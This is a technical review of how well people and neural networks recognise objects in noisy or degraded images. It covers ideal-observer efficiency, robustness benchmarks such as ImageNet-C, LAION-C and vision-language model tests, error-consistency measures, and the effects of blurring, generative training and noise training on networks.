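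The low-resolution results also help us judge how well people average out speckle. In one condition, Malik and colleagues shuffled all the pixels within squares 20 pixels wide. Shuffling doesn't change a square's average colour, so averaging each square would still recover a 16-by-16 version of the 320-pixel picture. Participants named only 25% of the objects. The pictures and tasks differed from Torralba's, and there were again only three photographs, but the score suggests that people do not average over areas this large even when it would probably help.

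Low resolution is the closest of these degradations to ordinary experience. Distant objects and small pictures on a screen also lack fine detail, and people have had a lifetime of practice with them. Experiments with low-resolution images are less informative about the effects of rain, dirt or a faulty camera, which add false detail.

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people can name. A minimal recognisable image is a patch that most people identify correctly but can no longer recognise after slightly more cropping or at a slightly lower resolution. Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people need surprisingly little visual information. The sudden drop in recognition also shows that people can tolerate only so much loss of information.

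Redundancy can account for both findings. A photograph of a whole horse shows a head, legs, a mane and an outline, so losing part of one of these leaves plenty of evidence that it is a horse. A minimal image lacks this redundancy, so a loss that nobody would notice in the full photograph may remove something essential for recognition. Random corruption affects the whole picture and seldom destroys all of the evidence at once. An object mostly hidden behind another may be much closer to a minimal image, even if the visible part is sharp.

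### How much of the available information people use

In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) compared people with the ideal observer on a task simple enough to calculate the ideal observer's performance exactly. The objects were a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each drawn from eight viewpoints. On each trial, one of these 32 pictures appeared for a second in independent noise, and the observer pressed a button to name the object. The only two human observers had co-written the paper and had studied all 32 views beforehand.

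The ideal observer for this task stores the 32 clean pictures as templates. It gives each object i a score by adding up the evidence for its eight views j:

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(−Dᵢⱼ / 2σ²)

Here Dᵢⱼ is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the noisy image and the template, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A closer match gives a higher score. The ideal observer chooses the object with the highest total score, without having to identify the view.

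The researchers then found the contrast at which each observer, human or ideal, was right 79% of the time. Efficiency is the squared ratio of the ideal observer's contrast to the person's, so an efficiency of 4% means that the person needs five times as much contrast.

| What the observers saw | Efficiency at naming | Contrast needed, compared with the ideal | Efficiency at detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
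| Line drawings | 2.7% | 6.1 times | 4.6% |
| Shaded objects | 3.3% | 5.5 times | Not tested |
| Large silhouettes | 4.5% | 4.7 times | 1.5% |
| Small silhouettes | 7.8% | 3.6 times | 4.7% |
| Letters in fine noise | 12.5% | 2.8 times | Not tested |
| Letters in coarse noise | 16.3% | 2.5 times | Not tested |

The letter test used the 26 capitals and had no time limit. Its results agree with the efficiencies of 12 to 20% that Denis Pelli's group had measured for ordinary letters. Parish and Sperling (1991) reported a higher efficiency, 42%, for letters filtered to a single band of detail. Liu, Knill and Kersten, in *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, found efficiencies of up to 20% when people judged noisy views of a bent-wire object they had learned.

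Random activity in the observers' visual systems, or internal noise, was not the main cause of their low efficiency. Tjan and colleagues measured thresholds at several levels of image noise and calculated how quickly the required signal grew as that noise increased. A constant amount of internal noise does not affect this rate, and efficiencies calculated from the rate were almost the same low values.

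Size had a larger effect on efficiency. The large silhouettes were about three times as wide as the small ones, so they covered roughly ten times as many pixels. The ideal observer used all of the extra pixels, but people gained less from them, so human efficiency fell. Uncertainty about exactly where to look and difficulty detecting the object were also important factors. Poor detection does not strictly limit naming efficiency, though, because both human observers named silhouettes more efficiently than they detected them.

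Poor use of fine detail does not seem to explain people's low efficiency. Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, removed the fine detail so that the ideal observer could not benefit from it, and human efficiency did not improve. Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003), in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, point to a different cause. They propose that people detect the parts of a pattern separately, so efficiency falls as the number of parts increases.

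People can tolerate a lot of noise despite such low efficiencies because a typical image contains more information than they need to recognise it. In the earlier black-and-white example, the template matcher led by 12.8 standard deviations at 90% replacement. A viewer with 4% efficiency would have a fifth of that lead, about 2.6 standard deviations, and would still choose the right picture over a single unrelated one about 96% of the time.

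The lead is proportional to the share of intact pixels, so the waste means this viewer needs five times as many intact pixels as the ideal observer. If the ideal observer could manage with 2% of the pixels intact, the viewer would need 10%. Those shares correspond to 98% and 90% replacement, which both sound extreme.

These figures come from a few practised observers and a handful of known shapes. Efficiency could be quite different when people name a dog in a photograph they haven't seen before.

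### Expectation and time

A viewer's expectations also affect the threshold. Every forced-choice experiment creates some expectation, because participants know that the answer is one of 10 or 16 names. In everyday vision, expectations come from context instead, such as the bathroom around Torralba's sink.

In the second experiment by Jang and colleagues, 20 new participants watched 800 photographs emerge gradually from pixel noise, and 90.3% of their answers were correct. An image took about four seconds to reach an SSNR of 0.25. The noise pattern stayed the same throughout each trial, so participants could not average it out over time.

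Different people needed similar amounts of signal to recognise the same photograph. When the researchers split the participants at random into two groups, the groups' average thresholds for individual images had a correlation of 0.94, so most of the variation between images came from the photographs rather than the participants. An average threshold such as 0.255 does not show these differences between easy and hard pictures.

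Running such a sequence in reverse can give a different threshold. A viewer who already knows what the object is may still see it after it dissolves past the point where it first became visible. This dependence on what came before is called hysteresis. A viewer who has recently seen the object can also find it earlier as it emerges, a related effect called priming. To check that people still see the object rather than just remember it, an experimenter can mix in equally degraded pictures of other things.

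Prior knowledge has an especially clear effect on two-tone images, in which every grey has become black or white. Murata, Hamada and colleagues (2014) describe such images as unrecognisable for the first few seconds, and note that information about the object makes them easier to recognise. This information doesn't change the pixels, so the improvement comes from a change in the viewer.

Wrong expectations may make an image harder to recognise. According to *Object Recognition’s Garden Path*, an early mistake about which regions belong together, or which are object and which are background, could lead a viewer to a set of wrong answers. This would put people at a disadvantage when an image emerges slowly, because they have time to guess before it is clear. Thresholds measured with gradual sequences therefore reflect both how well a person sees and the effects of their earlier guesses.

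People who expect to see an object can see it even when it is not there. Paras and Webster (2013), in *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, asked eight people to search for faces in spatially correlated noise, with no time limit. The participants reported more than 1,000 faces, almost all upright, and assigned an expression to 64% of them. They identified eyes in 95% of the faces, usually in dark patches, but a nose or a mouth in only about two thirds.

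One half of each image was random noise, and the other half was its mirror image. Without this symmetry, people saw faces rarely and often indistinctly. Paras and Webster had also told people to look for faces, so the experiment did not measure how often people would see them spontaneously in a cloud or a rock.

Participants did not confuse these impressions with real faces. In a further test, six people rated noise images as much less face-like than computer-generated faces, even when the researchers had added two dark spots to the noise as eyes. Adding the spots also did not produce the N170, an electrical brain response typical of real faces, or the usual pattern of eye movements. Seeing something face-like in noise therefore does not involve all the processing that seeing a real face does.

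## People and networks tested on the same degraded images

When researchers first gave people and neural networks the same degraded photographs, people were clearly better at naming what was in them. By 2025, the best networks matched or outperformed people on most of the distortions in a new test, though they still made different mistakes. Recent tests of models that answer questions about pictures used much lighter noise than people can tolerate.

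### People ahead, 2018 to 2021

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three convolutional networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) on 12 kinds of image degradation. The networks had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People completed 82,880 trials in total, but most experiments had only five or six participants, and the colour experiment had three.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, such as when a photograph was turned grey. People did better on all the other distortions. Their lead was small for low contrast, phase noise and a manipulation that gives the waves that make up each picture the same amplitudes in every picture. It was larger for additive noise, blur, rotation, the removal of coarse detail, and three distortions that jumble local detail.

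The study has no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces some of the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues expected people to cope with it about as well as with additive noise, but they based this on informal comparisons. The study therefore shows that people outperform networks on additive noise, which alters every pixel, but does not show this for salt-and-pepper noise.

As the images got worse, the networks' answers also narrowed to fewer categories, while people kept spreading theirs fairly evenly. In strong additive noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, and in phase noise it favoured "dog" and "bird". Geirhos and colleagues measured this bias with the entropy of the answers, which is log₂ 16 = 4 bits for an observer who uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 for one who always gives the same answer. How often each category occurred in training did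 not fully explain the bias. Making the networks choose more randomly among their candidate answers restored the variety, but accuracy fell sharply.

Jang and colleagues put numbers on the gap in 2021. These are the SSNR levels at which people and standard networks reached 50% accuracy:

| | Pixel noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

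The networks needed a ratio of photograph weight to noise weight 3.4 times as high as people needed in pixel noise, and 1.8 times as high in phase-scrambled noise.

Of the two kinds of noise, pixel noise was harder for the networks but easier for people. Unmatched contrast can't explain this reversal, because people and networks were tested on the same two kinds of noise. The most likely cause is that people benefit from averaging over nearby pixels, whereas a network that relies on fine local patterns loses them when each pixel has its own error.

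### When noise stopped being unfamiliar

ImageNet-C, a 2019 test set, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet pictures. For years it was the standard test of whether a network trained on clean photographs could handle unfamiliar corruptions.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of corrupted images, no longer tests how well recent models handle unfamiliar corruption. Many of these models are trained on LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web, many of them grainy, blurred or badly compressed. A model that does well on noisy images may therefore have seen similar ones in training.

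They give three pieces of evidence. A search of LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions readily turned up similar pictures. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while their new test set was about 70 from it. Recent models had levelled off at high scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new set were lower and more spread out.

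The search shows that such pictures exist in the training data, but not how many there are or how heavy their noise is. A web photograph with visible grain has far less noise than one with 80% of its pixels replaced, so the models may still have had little or no training on very heavy noise. The low scores on the new set are also ambiguous, since a distortion can make an image hard to recognise simply by destroying the object.

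To check whether the new distortions had removed the information needed to recognise the objects, Li and colleagues gave one large CLIP-based model extra training on more than 336,000 images with those distortions. If the information had been lost, the training would not have helped. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after this training, and compares the best human observer with the best model that had no such training.

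| Distortion | What it does | Before | After | Best person and best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour | 45% | 81% | About level |
| Glitched | Shifts segments of the picture and its colour channels | 70% | 97% | About level |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments | 51% | 94% | About level, with people ahead at the strongest setting |
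| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64% | 90% | Model well ahead |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 25% | 67% | Model well ahead |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of a grid of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 88% | 98% | Model well ahead |

The human results come from 19 students who completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory and could earn a cash bonus for good scores. They had 2.5 seconds to view each image and another 2 seconds to choose among 16 categories. Participants in the 2018 study saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so shorter viewing times do not explain why the models caught up.

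The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people on each distortion, and the winning model can change from one distortion to the next. People still beat most of the models on Mosaic and Glitched pictures. Li and colleagues also think the models probably used background pixels, which would help them name the object without a better view of it.

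Vertical Lines is the clearest case of models failing to use information that was in the images. At the strongest setting, people beat every model that had not trained on the distortion. The model with extra training on it averaged 93.6% over the five strengths, so it must have scored at least 68% at the strongest, even if it scored 100% on the other four. The lines therefore carried enough information to name most of the objects.

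None of the six distortions in LAION-C is random pixel noise, so it does not provide a new noise threshold to compare with those of Jang and colleagues. It does show that models can now match people on several kinds of damage that were probably absent from their training data, which makes it less likely that the models' better scores on noisy images come only from training on such images.

### Vision-language models in noise

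Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. Researchers usually test them with multiple-choice questions instead of asking them to name an object, so the models' scores are not directly comparable with human recognition thresholds.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 openly available models from four families on 49 types of image change, at a total of 133 settings. Noise was one of the milder problems. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the most harmful noise was shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. At its highest setting, it lowered scores by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the family. Enlarging the picture sixfold lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, warping it as if it were printed on rubber by 23 to 29, and turning it upside down by 10.

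The drop in percentage points understates the effect of noise, because the models could answer many of the questions without the picture. Removing the picture lowered average accuracy from 88% to about 41%, so the picture contributed about 47 points. Strong shot noise removed 10% to 30% of that contribution.

Surprisingly, the mildest setting of "glass blur", which displaces detail locally as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8 points on average, more than the stronger settings did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moving detail disturbs the patches into which these models divide an image, while noise leaves each patch's layout intact. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, pixel shuffling could be harder for such models than additive noise.

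The noise in this benchmark was light, however. The highest setting for salt-and-pepper noise replaced 8% of the pixels, and the strongest additive Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range. By contrast, people in the shuffling experiment by Malik and colleagues still named most objects after 80% of the pixels had been moved. The benchmark shows that ordinary camera noise does limited harm, but it includes no human scores for comparison.

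Models that companies host on their own servers also tolerate moderate noise. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten of these models the same questions about 680 computer-drawn scenes, such as gear trains, clock faces and stacks of blocks. They then added Gaussian noise at three strengths, up to a standard deviation of 40, and asked again.

| Model | Clean | Strongest grain |
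|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 5 lost the most when grain was added, at 6.1 points, while six of the ten models lost less than 2.6. Models that were more accurate on clean images were not consistently more tolerant of grain, as the top two models show. Some of the weaker models could not fall far because their scores were already low. In the main test, which had no grain, four of the ten scored within thirteen points of what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, after a correction for that baseline.

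We can learn little about heavy corruption from this experiment. If σ is measured on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the strongest grain had a standard deviation of about 16% of the range, and bold lines on a plain background stay legible at that level. By contrast, when people's accuracy on photographs with pixel noise was 50%, the noise had nearly three times the weight of the photograph. Jawaid and colleagues caution against treating the small differences between models as a precise measure of robustness. They added grain to find out whether poor legibility explained the models' reasoning mistakes, and it mostly did not.

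Accuracy can also hide much of what noise and blur do to a model's answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C from 849 multiple-choice questions, corrupting each question's picture in 19 ways at five strengths. They tested 13 models on the resulting 80,655 versions.

Corruption lowered average accuracy from 52% to 45%, with 12% of all answers changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Few of the gains look like better perception. A model that can no longer recognise the image will sometimes pick the correct option by luck, and Sui and colleagues interpret the gains at high severity as instability.

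Even when the models still answered correctly, they were slightly less certain, spreading their probability more evenly over the options and, on average, giving the correct one less. Of the five families of corruption, which included noise, blur did the most damage to answers that had been right on the clean picture.

These figures overstate the effect on typical questions. The researchers kept only questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, and left out those that any model could answer from a ruined picture. BENCH-C is therefore better for studying how answers change than for measuring how often they are wrong.

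Li and colleagues also tested two leading hosted models of 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of LAION-C, which has harsher distortions. Both had considerable difficulty. Together, these tests suggest that vision-language models have little trouble with light noise and more with unusual rearrangements of the picture.

### Comparing mistakes as well as scores

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide. Suppose that a person and a network classify the same 100 images, with these results:

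| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 62 | 18 |
| **Person wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The person is right on 80 images and the network on 70. They are both right or both wrong on 62 + 12 = 74. Some of that agreement would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which makes 62%. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

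κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

A value of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative values mean they agree less often than chance predicts.

Unequal accuracy limits the maximum κ. If the network had misclassified all 20 images the person got wrong and 10 others, the two would have agreed on 90 images, and κ would be 0.74. A perfect network would agree with this person on 80 images, the number expected by chance, so κ would be 0. A low κ can therefore mean that a network uses different cues from people, or just that it makes few mistakes.

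On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues note that earlier work found the same range for older, less accurate models, and they conclude that models have become better at the task without becoming more like people. This is plausible, but some of the low values could arise because unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be.

The agreement also depends on how hard the images are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the settings of different distortions have no common scale, so the strength of a certain blur can't be compared with that of a certain amount of noise. They instead used how difficult people found the images as the scale. Their data came from the existing model-vs-human benchmark, which contains human and model answers to the kinds of distortion that Geirhos and colleagues introduced.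 It has four people in each condition.

For each condition they converted accuracy a to log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and calculated

Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

For example, a fall from 90% to 50% accuracy lowers the log odds by 2.2. If people's log odds on undistorted images had a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by it would give a Δ of −4.4. A statistical fit then sorted the conditions into four groups: nearly undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison of models because agreement between people who are guessing is uninformative.

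The study compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and image-text models such as CLIP. It scored each model by combining error consistency with a stricter measure, how often the model and a person choose the same wrong category, and dividing the result by the agreement between one person and another.

| | Closest to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard images | Image-text models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
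| Very hard images | Image-text models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but the abstract and results agree with the table. No model matched people as closely as people matched one another.

The change is sharpest with additive noise. In moderate noise, convolutional networks tended to fail on the same images as people and often chose the same wrong category. In strong noise, their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. ResNet-152's "bottle" answers would have this effect, because a network that answers "bottle" to every image is right only on the bottles, however hard each image is for people.

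Xu and colleagues suggest that mild damage leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so recognisers that rely on different cues can still succeed and fail on the same pictures. A slightly damaged picture may also look like one particular other thing, which misleads both people and networks. Stronger damage removes fine texture, which convolutional networks depend on more than transformers do. However, the two types of network differ in training data as well as design, and the study cannot separate the effects of each.

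### Blurring the test images

Researchers have also used the model-vs-human benchmark to debate what makes a network's mistakes human-like. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell categories apart. Generative models learn what images look like well enough to produce new ones. Researchers can turn a generative model into a classifier by finding the category whose description best fits a given picture.

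In 2023 Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google model that makes pictures from text, this way. It reached an error consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest on record at the time. Its shape bias was 0.99, close to the human 0.96. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. Jaini and colleagues suggested that the generative training, or the noise used in it, might explain these results. If so, human vision might also depend on an internal model of what the world looks like.

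In February 2026, Wolff, Klein and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They tested this explanation by removing fine detail from the images given to an ordinary CLIP model, without retraining it.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
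|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP model, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP model, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

The blur, which had a spread of 2.5 pixels, closed more than half of the gap between the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another. The model then agreed with people more than Imagen did. Almost every other model tested also became more human-like with some blurring, but too much blurring lowered error consistency again.

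Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human level, which raises the highest κ it could reach. But lower accuracy can't explain the gain by itself, because extra mistakes made at random would have reduced error consistency. The mistakes that blurring introduced must have tended to fall on pictures that people also found hard.

The shape-bias result is weaker evidence because the measure ignores every trial on which a model chooses neither the shape nor the texture category. A model can therefore score highly even if most of its answers match neither. Here accuracy stayed high enough to rule out that extreme case.

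Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it resembles what human vision does. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, especially in a picture shown for only 200 milliseconds. To test this, they replaced the blur with a filter based on a published model of how well people see detail of each size, set to a viewing time of 200 milliseconds. Error consistency was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur. This is the most persuasive part of their case because the filter came from separate experiments on human vision, not from a search for the best score.

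They also ran such a search. The resulting filter also kept mainly coarse detail, and it reached 0.38. The search used every image in the benchmark, leaving none for testing, so that figure is better read as an upper estimate.

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it should help a network cope with independent pixel noise whether or not it makes the network human-like. But error consistency rose across all the kinds of distortion in the benchmark, including those without noise, so noise removal can't fully explain the rise.

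Models still have room to improve. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model could in principle reach an error consistency of 0.674 with the people in the benchmark, compared with 0.43 between people. The figure for a model is higher because each person makes some idiosyncratic mistakes, so a model that succeeded and failed with the majority would agree with each individual better than the individuals agree with one another.

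### Whether generative training still matters

The blurring result shows that a model can make mistakes as human-like as Imagen's without generative training. Such training may still have an effect, but comparing Imagen with CLIP can't show whether it does, because the two models also differ in size, design and training data.

In May 2026 Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the kind of training and kept everything else the same. They used a type of network that can learn both tasks at once. For an image x and a category y, the rules of probability give

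log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right is the discriminative part, which rewards the network for giving the correct category. The second is the generative part, which rewards it for assigning high probability to real images. Both parts use the same outputs, which are one score per category for each image. The relative sizes of the scores give the category probabilities, and their combined size indicates how probable the image is.

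The researchers adjusted the generative and discriminative parts to a comparable scale, then gave them weights of α and 1 − α respectively. They trained 11 versions, with α ranging from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and compared them with people on six tests. The tests covered similarity judgements, gloss judgements, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, error consistency on distorted images, shape bias, and which parts of a picture matter for recognising the object.

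On all six tests, the most human-like version was a mixture, with the best α between 0.3 and 0.8. For error consistency, the best α was about 0.5 or 0.6. Chang Ortega and colleagues call this a "sweet spot" and argue that human-like vision needs a balance between the two kinds of learning.

A mixture did best on all six tests, but nine of the 11 versions are mixtures, so this would happen about 30% of the time if the best version on each test were a matter of luck. The purely generative version is also poorly suited to naming tests, because it never learned to assign categories. The mixtures did make more human-like errors than the purely discriminative version, which is the more useful comparison.

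Wolff and colleagues' explanation does not directly account for that difference, because every version received its input at the same resolution. However, the best mixtures still had lower error consistency than Imagen, while the blurred CLIP model had higher. So far, blurring the input has brought a network closer to people than this controlled amount of generative training has.

The two findings may also have a common cause. Chang Ortega and colleagues took pictures whose shape and texture conflicted and adjusted them step by step towards images to which each network assigned a higher probability. In the networks with more generative training, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained, roughly as in a blurred image. Generative training may therefore make errors more human-like partly by reducing a network's reliance on fine detail. Testing all 11 versions on blurred images would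 help to check this. If the mixtures lost their advantage over the discriminative network once the blur removed fine detail, the two explanations would largely be the same.

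## What training on noise changes

When a ready-made network recognises noisy images less well than people do, the cause could be its design or its training images. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the design the same, changing the training images, and testing the network again.

### How noise enters training

A network learns from labelled photographs in small batches. For each photograph, it assigns a probability to every category, and a formula called the loss computes a penalty that is large when the correct category got a low probability. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that make up its filters, to reduce the penalty.

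To train on noise, researchers corrupt the photographs just before the network receives them and leave the labels unchanged. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, aim to minimise the average of

L(f(clip(x + δ)), y)

where x is a photograph, y its category, δ the noise, f the network and L the loss. "Clip" cuts off values beyond black and white. Each photograph gets fresh noise every time, so the network gains nothing by memorising a pattern.

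Jang and colleagues retrained VGG-19 on images at a single SSNR. The lower they set it, the more noise the network learned to tolerate, but the worse it did on clean photographs. This kind of training includes no clean photographs, so it doesn't correct the network's errors on them. Heavy noise also makes fine detail useless, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to networks relying less on such detail. Contrast may also matter, because a photograph at an SSNR of 0.2 has only a fifth of its normal contrast, so full-contrast photographs differ from the ones used in training.

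Mixing clean and noisy images largely solves the problem. Jang and colleagues got the best results by combining clean images with noisy ones at an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1 the noisy images were too hard to learn from. Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, and their ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

### Networks that handle only the noise they know

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on different sets of distortions. The table shows the networks' accuracy on clean colour photographs, on additive noise with a width of 0.35, and on salt-and-pepper noise replacing 20% of the pixels. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

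| Trained on | Clean colour | Additive noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (People, for comparison) | 88.5% | 45.6% | Not tested |
| Clean colour only | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Additive noise only | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Both noises | 10.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Additive noise and clean colour | 97.9% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| Everything except additive noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
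| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |

The network trained on additive noise beat people by 35 percentage points on that noise. The one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on the same images, or about 4% after the correction for guessing. Training on more kinds of image hardly helped. The networks in the last two rows were trained on eight kinds, including blurred, rotated and low-contrast images, and still did badly on the noise left out of their training.

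The failure on salt-and-pepper noise is especially surprising because heavy additive noise also turns many pixels pure black or white. A quarter of the noisy training images had noise this heavy, though their other pixels were noisy too.

The low scores on clean photographs are harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues added both kinds of noise to grey pictures at 30% contrast, and the noise levels included zero, so about one in eight of the additive-noise network's training images had no noise. Its score of 8.1% on clean colour photographs must be partly due to their unfamiliar colour or contrast. Contrast probably mattered more, since the network still scored only 9.8% on full-contrast grey pictures. The single-SSNR experiment is better evidence that training only on noisy images reduces clean accuracy.

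The comparison with people is also weaker because, as Jang and colleagues point out, Geirhos and colleagues used the same object images for training and testing. The networks may have remembered some of these images, which could have inflated the 80.3%. But that can't explain why they failed on other types of noise, where remembering the objects should have helped too.

### Training that carries over to other corruptions

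Later experiments found more transfer between types of noise. When Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on clean images and images with pixel noise, it also did well on salt-and-pepper noise generated using Geirhos and colleagues' method. Rusak and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's impulse noise from 24% to 57% by training on additive noise.

Rusak and colleagues note that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. One way to compare the studies is to divide the standard deviation of the noise by the contrast of the picture beneath it, where 1 is full contrast. The ratio is 0.5 for Rusak and colleagues and 0.67 for Jang and colleagues at an SSNR of 0.2. For Geirhos and colleagues, it is 0.67 at the noise width of 0.35 used in the test and 1.7 at the maximum width, ignoring clipping. Six of the eight training levels in Geirhos and colleagues' study were about as strong as the noise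 in Jang and colleagues' transfer test, or weaker, so noise strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Clean images in the training mix don't explain the difference either, because the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on additive noise and clean photographs still scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. The starting weights are a more promising explanation. Geirhos and colleagues began with random weights, whereas the other two groups began with networks already trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. Rusak and colleagues also tried starting from random weights and got worse results. The studies differ in other ways too, including the exact type of noise, and none changed these factors one at a time.

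Rusak and colleagues then replaced ordinary noise with noise from a small second network, the generator. It turns random numbers into noise and learns which distribution of values most increases the classifier's loss. The total size of the noise is fixed, and the generator treats every pixel separately, so it can't produce shapes. Training alternates between the classifier and the generator. Some training images carry noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle that noise.

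Unlike methods for making adversarial examples, the generator produces noise without access to the photograph that the noise will cover. Even so, a standard ResNet-50 failed with less than half as much generated noise as Gaussian noise. After training against generators, the network could withstand 3.5 times as much Gaussian noise as before, compared with 1.9 times after ordinary noise training.

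| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | The 12 that are not noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% |
| Adversarially chosen noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 44% |

The table supports both readings of noise training, that it makes networks more robust in general and that it makes them familiar with a type of noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on the three noise corruptions by about 31 points, from 27% to 58%, and on the other 12 by about 5 points. Most of the improvement was therefore on corruptions resembling the training noise, but some was on blur, pixelation and image compression.

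Jang and colleagues collected 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions to test networks on natural scenes. A standard VGG-19 and one trained with artificial noise did equally well in clear conditions, but the noise-trained network did better in bad weather, especially when human raters had judged the visual noise to be moderate or strong. The test covered only eight vehicle types.

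In a commentary on this work, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) argues that experiments with two types of noise are poorly suited to show how networks generalise. The weather and salt-and-pepper tests partly address this objection because they used corruptions absent from the extra training. But transfer was limited even between the two training noises, pixel noise and phase-scrambled noise. A network trained on only one of them did not improve on the other.

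Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, found a similar limit with six convolutional networks. After training on objects in Gaussian noise, the networks were much better at recognising objects under impulse, shot and speckle noise, and under pixelation and compression. They improved little on most of the other corruptions. Noise training seems to give robustness to a family of related corruptions. Corruptions that look alike to a person do not always belong to the same family, as Geirhos and colleagues found with their networks.

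### What noise training trades away

Noise training can make a network worse at recognising objects in fog or at low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by the spatial frequencies that each corruption affects. Natural images are weakest at high frequencies, which carry fine detail, so white noise obscures that detail first. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. A network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse content, so it is more likely to fail when fog alters that content.

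Fine detail is useful to a network even when people can barely see it. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only very high frequencies, and some reached 50% accuracy. With only very low frequencies, which left simple blobs of colour, networks exceeded 30%. Training on clean photographs does not penalise a network for relying on fine detail, even though noise easily corrupts it.

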